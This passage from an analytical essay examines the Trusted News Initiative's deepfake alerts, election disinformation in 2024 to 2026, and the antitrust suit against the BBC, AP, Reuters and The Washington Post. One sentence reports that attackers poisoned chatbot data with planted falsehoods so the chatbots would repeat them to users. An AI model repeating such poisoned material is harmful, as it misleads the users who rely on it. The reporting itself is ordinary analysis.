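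Carter also mentions a survey in which 87.4% of people in Britain were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results. Given that 16 cases went viral, this concern could reflect sensible caution or alarm caused by repeated warnings. One incident suggests that the warnings themselves can do harm. Social media users decided that a Reform UK candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, and he received abuse over the rumour. Stockwell blamed persistent "overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating an environment in which such theories could thrive.

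De Nadal and Jančárik also worry that governments can use alarm over fake news to justify laws that restrict journalism. This is a reason for newsrooms to describe the threat carefully. The TNI's private warnings at least avoid frightening the public, although their secrecy causes other problems.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The evidence for 2025 is patchier, even though more than 100 national elections were due that year. According to *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report from the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, news coverage of election deepfakes fell noticeably, and comprehensive data for the year is unavailable. Since researchers have relied heavily on news reports, a lower count for 2025 could simply mean that journalists had lost interest.

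The kinds of misuse did change. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes financial scams, attempts to lower turnout and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties were making the problem worse. Attackers also used data poisoning, planting false material so that chatbots would repeat it to users. The TNI's alerts are poorly suited to data poisoning, because there may be no single post for a platform to take down and each user may get a different answer.

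CIVICUS regards AI more as a new layer in existing influence operations than as a threat on its own. Not all political use of AI is deceptive. Of the incidents in CIVICUS's figures that involved national parties and candidates, 38% were beneficial, and 16% were about civic outreach or accessibility.

Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) said that some people were passing off wholly invented images as real during the 2026 elections. Others used AI pictures only as illustrations, which raised the question of how prominently to label them. Minor edits to genuine photographs also led people to suspect that the whole picture was fake. But the British fact-checking charity's biggest investigation of the campaign was about misleading bar charts in local election leaflets, a trick it had been writing about for well over a decade.

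This fits the sceptics' view that older kinds of deception still matter more, at least in Britain. It also gives some support to the worry about trust, because fact-checkers now have to defend real photographs as well as expose false ones.

### The TNI and the BBC in 2026

A search of recent news finds no current TNI activity. As with 2024, that does not prove the alerts have stopped, but the partnership no longer visibly leads the public discussion as it did with its conferences. In an October article about the first month of her publication Athena, Cecil noted that the British government was planning a national centre to fight disinformation from hostile states.

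The BBC is still working on the problem under other names. In July 2026 its World Service announced "Trust is Earned", a forum in São Paulo where journalists, experts and audiences would discuss online misinformation (Swift, 2026, *BBC World Service to host São Paulo disinformation forum*).

The World Service also ran a research project called Global Signals with the social media analysis specialists CASM Technology. The researchers studied more than 100,000 posts from known disinformation accounts and over 54,000 posts that mentioned the BBC. The posts came from 11 platforms between February and May 2026, and the project concentrated on Russian and Arabic. Linden (2026) reported in *BBC World Service launches research into global disinformation* that the researchers found networks creating fake BBC personas and content in both languages, but did not say how much of this material was made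 with AI or whether the BBC warned its TNI partners about it.

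## The objection that joint alerts suppress rival publishers

Many publishers outside the TNI compete with its members for readers. Critics say that when the BBC, Reuters, Google and Meta agree on what counts as a dangerous falsehood, they can keep those publishers from reaching readers. A small website that gets most of its readers through Facebook and YouTube could go out of business if the platforms made its posts hard to find. The owner would have good reason to be suspicious if the platforms did so after a warning from a competitor.

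Joint decisions also make mistakes harder to correct. If one newspaper wrongly dismisses a story, another can run it and win readers, but if most large publishers and platforms dismiss it together, there may be nobody left with the reach to prove them wrong. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Should Treat Viewpoint Discrimination As Antitrust Violation* (2025), an opinion article, goes further and calls such coordination "collusion in plain sight".

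### The antitrust suit

In January 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccine group he led, Children's Health Defense, and several others sued The Washington Post, the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters in a Texas federal court. That May the judge agreed to move the case to New York, and the plaintiffs dropped it within days, according to Law360's *Children's Health Defense et al v. WP Company, LLC et al* (2023). The Daily Signal's *Legacy Media Can't Conspire to Crush Independent Publishers, DOJ Argues* dates the current suit to the same month, so they seem to have refiled almost immediately. The suit was later transferred to the federal court in Washington, D.C. The 2025 court papers list Children's Health Defense and Jim Hoft, founder of the website Gateway Pundit, among the plaintiffs, but not Kennedy, who is now the US health secretary.

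The US Constitution's free-speech guarantee restrains the government, not private companies, which is presumably why the plaintiffs turned to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits separate businesses from acting together in ways that unreasonably restrain trade. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the TNI's members of a group boycott.

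The plaintiffs say TNI members worked together to keep rival publishers off the big platforms when those publishers contradicted mainstream reporting on Covid-19 and American politics. According to the complaint, the TNI targeted claims that the virus was man-made, that it was no more dangerous to some groups than seasonal flu, and that immunity from infection worked better than vaccination. The plaintiffs say platforms then hid their posts or closed their accounts, and that they lost advertising, donations and website visitors as a result. They allege that Meta, Google, Microsoft and Twitter took part, but have not sued those companies.

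The four news organisations have asked the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law. The defendants describe the TNI as "an industry information-sharing partnership". They say that even on the plaintiffs' account, members at most decided together what counted as misinformation and flagged some of it, and each platform then followed its own policies. They also argue that antitrust law does not cover lost competition in "the marketplace of ideas".

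### What the Justice Department argued

The US Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) in the case on 11 July 2025. Federal law allows the department to give its views in any case before a federal court, but the judge can reject them. The department said it took no position on the facts or on whether the judge should dismiss the case.

The department said the defendants were wrong about the marketplace of ideas. It argued that people choose news partly for its quality and point of view, so they can be harmed when competitors restrict what is on offer, even if prices stay the same. The defendants had relied on earlier cases in which courts ruled against failed political candidates. The department replied that those candidates had lost elections, whereas these plaintiffs say they lost customers and income.

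The main precedent is a 1945 Supreme Court ruling against the Associated Press, which is also a defendant in the TNI case. Its by-laws stopped members from selling news to non-members and let them block competitors from joining. The court said that publishers had to obey the Sherman Act like everyone else, but the ruling does not show that the TNI did anything similar. The Associated Press had written rules and could fine a member $1,000 or suspend it for breaking them, whereas no comparable TNI rule is public.

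The department also distinguished between sharing information and agreeing what to do with it. It cited a case about dentists who jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers. The Supreme Court found that the agreement harmed competition without needing a detailed study of the market. Courts are usually more lenient when competitors exchange information, or set a voluntary standard, without agreeing how to act on it. They then apply the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

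The department believes the TNI's activities could come under Section 1 even if members only defined misinformation and flagged it for each other. Coming under Section 1 does not make the activities illegal. The department also warned that a "voluntary" standard can be compulsory in practice.

Sperry and Gilman (2025), in *Antitrust and Collusion on Regulating Misinformation*, noted that Kennedy used to chair Children's Health Defense. The government was therefore commenting on a case brought by a cabinet member's old organisation. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Ben Sperry and Daniel Gilman on DOJ’s Stance in News Antitrust Suit*, they thought the government's statement clearly favoured the plaintiffs despite its claim to neutrality. But they also wrote that if any antitrust case about content moderation and news could succeed, "this might well be it".

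The defendants replied in August that the department had filed too late and had not addressed whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an agreement to boycott anyone, according to MLex's *Washington Post, BBC, AP, Reuters say US DOJ too late* (2025). The boycott point is more important because, even if antitrust law protects competition between viewpoints, the plaintiffs still need facts that suggest an illegal agreement.

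Two weeks later the plaintiffs took up the department's arguments in their own filing, the latest development listed in Law360's *Childrens Health Defense et al v. W P Co LLC et al*. Web searches in late 2026 found no ruling on the request to dismiss, so the case appears still pending, though this is unconfirmed.

Courts have recently thrown out two suits with similar themes. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed X's claim that advertisers had illegally boycotted the platform. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that the judge said X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if it had lost revenue. In July another judge dismissed a suit brought on behalf of Hoft and an anti-vaccine activist against misinformation researchers. DiResta, one of the researchers, reported in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026)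 that the judge found the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case.

Neither decision binds the judge in Washington. The TNI plaintiffs are complaining about competitors, which is a more traditional antitrust claim than X's complaint about its customers. But they will also have to connect their losses to something the defendants did illegally.

The Justice Department's interest in joint decisions by news organisations goes beyond this case. It is investigating whether the White House television pool broke antitrust law when it halted coverage of President Trump, according to Law360's *DOJ Investigating White House TV Pool For Halting Coverage*. The TNI's American members therefore have reason to word alerts carefully, whether or not the plaintiffs win.

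### How well the TNI's reply holds up

The TNI says in its defence that it reserves alerts for immediate threats to life or elections, that members decide separately how to respond to them, and that it does not interfere with members' editorial stance.

If members kept to that threshold, some of the claims in the lawsuit should never have led to an alert. The claim that the virus was man-made, for example, may be false, but it doesn't seem to threaten anyone's life immediately. Perhaps the TNI never sent an alert about it, and the plaintiffs are blaming the TNI for decisions the platforms made themselves. Or perhaps members were applying the looser Covid-19 terms of March 2020. Reading the alerts would settle the question, but they are secret.

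The argument that members decide separately is stronger, because the Justice Department's distinction then favors the TNI. Platforms had their own rules about Covid-19 and could have removed the plaintiffs' posts without hearing from the BBC. However, the TNI's published terms go slightly beyond sharing information, because platforms are also expected to review flagged posts and publishers to avoid repeating them. The plaintiffs could call this an understanding about how to act. The defendants could reply that a promise to review a post is not a promise to remove it, which seems the more natural reading.

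Separate decisions can still influence each other. A moderator will probably take a warning from the BBC more seriously than a complaint from a stranger, which is the point of the system. This makes the TNI useful when the BBC is right, but it also makes the BBC's mistakes more harmful.

The assurance about editorial stance protects the freedom of members such as The Washington Post to publish what they like. Children's Health Defense is not a member, and the assurance does not address its complaint, which is about reaching readers through the platforms.

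The plaintiffs' argument has a weakness too, because it treats a loss of variety as a loss to readers. A court applying the rule of reason can also consider the quality of news. If an alert kept a dangerous fake cure out of people's feeds, they would have seen fewer claims but had better information.

### Forged recordings and disputed claims

The lawsuit is about Covid-19, but members would send deepfake warnings through the same channel, and a publisher could make the same complaint about them.

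Flagging a forged recording does differ from flagging a disputed claim. A candidate either said the words on a recording or did not. Members may struggle to find out which, but they do not have to take a political or scientific position to do so. Whether infection gives better immunity than vaccination depends on the vaccine, the variant and the outcome measured, and the answer can change as evidence comes in. Members who flag the claim that it does are taking a side in a debate they also report on, against publishers who take the other side.

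A deepfake alert is therefore easier to defend. Readers may want a wide range of opinions about a candidate, but few want invented quotations. But the Justice Department's distinction depends on what members agree to do as well as whether the material is false. AFP is sharing information if it tells the others that a voice appears to be cloned and explains why. If all the members promise not to carry the recording, however, they are agreeing on the content of their products and may have to justify that agreement, which should be easy when the recording is an obvious fake.

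A joint alert would be much harder to defend if the recording turned out to be genuine. Suppose a small news site obtains a secret recording of a candidate discussing bribes. The candidate says it is AI-generated, a TNI member believes this and warns the others, and the platforms limit the recording's spread. A week after the election, a witness confirms that it was real. The site has lost its biggest story, and voters did not hear it in time. This would support the critics' case better than most of the Covid-19 claims do, because members would have helped suppress a competitor's accurate reporting. Politicians could also learn to trigger alerts by calling genuine recordings fake.

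Members could reduce the risk by stating how confident they are and what they have checked, and by sending corrections as quickly as warnings. They could also make clear that every recipient is free to disagree. This would also help legally, since the Supreme Court has said that voluntary standards can benefit competition when they come with "meaningful safeguards".

Satire creates a different problem. A comedian who clones a prime minister's voice for a sketch and labels it as a joke is not trying to deceive anyone, so the sketch is not disinformation. But people may copy the clip without the label. If the fake prime minister jokes that polling day has moved to Friday, the copy could keep some voters at home, so members could reasonably warn each other about it. They would need to say clearly that the original is satire, or a platform might remove both. Mistakenly removing the original would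 be worse than mistakenly removing an ordinary forgery, because political satire usually expresses a real opinion.

### What outsiders can check

In April 2022 somebody asked the BBC for its TNI records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. The request covered agreements, by-laws and anything setting out members' "expectations of how to act", as well as emails with technology companies about subjects such as vaccines and Kennedy. The BBC refused. The requester then narrowed the request to the agreements and other documents about how members should act, and the BBC refused again.

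The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, upheld the refusal on 25 August 2022. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2022), the Act does not cover information that the BBC holds for "journalism, art or literature". Under a UK Supreme Court ruling, journalism does not have to be the main reason, as long as one of the BBC's reasons for holding the information has a sufficiently direct link to its output. The ICO found such a link because the request concerned discussions of what to broadcast and how TNI partners would monitor, gather and report news. Because it found that the documents fell outside the Act, it did not weigh the public interest in releasing them.

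The ICO's decision offers the plaintiffs only weak evidence. It refers to agreements on "the way in which the BBC and other TNI partners will act", and the Justice Department told the American court to look for an agreement about how to act. But the ICO was deciding why the BBC would hold such documents, not whether the agreements broke competition law, and partners can agree on how to monitor news without agreeing to exclude anyone.

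Outsiders therefore cannot use the Act to find out how many alerts members have sent, how many were about disputed claims rather than forgeries, or how often the warnings were wrong. Many of the other members are private companies, which the Act does not cover either.

The risks of spreading the falsehood or exposing a source are good reasons to keep a live alert secret, but they are much weaker reasons when the alert is several years old. The decision does not stop the BBC from releasing information voluntarily, and the TNI could publish yearly totals and a list of corrections without naming sources. Without such disclosure, the lawsuit may be the best chance of seeing the records. If the judge in Washington lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents from the defendants, though the court might keep some of them confidential.
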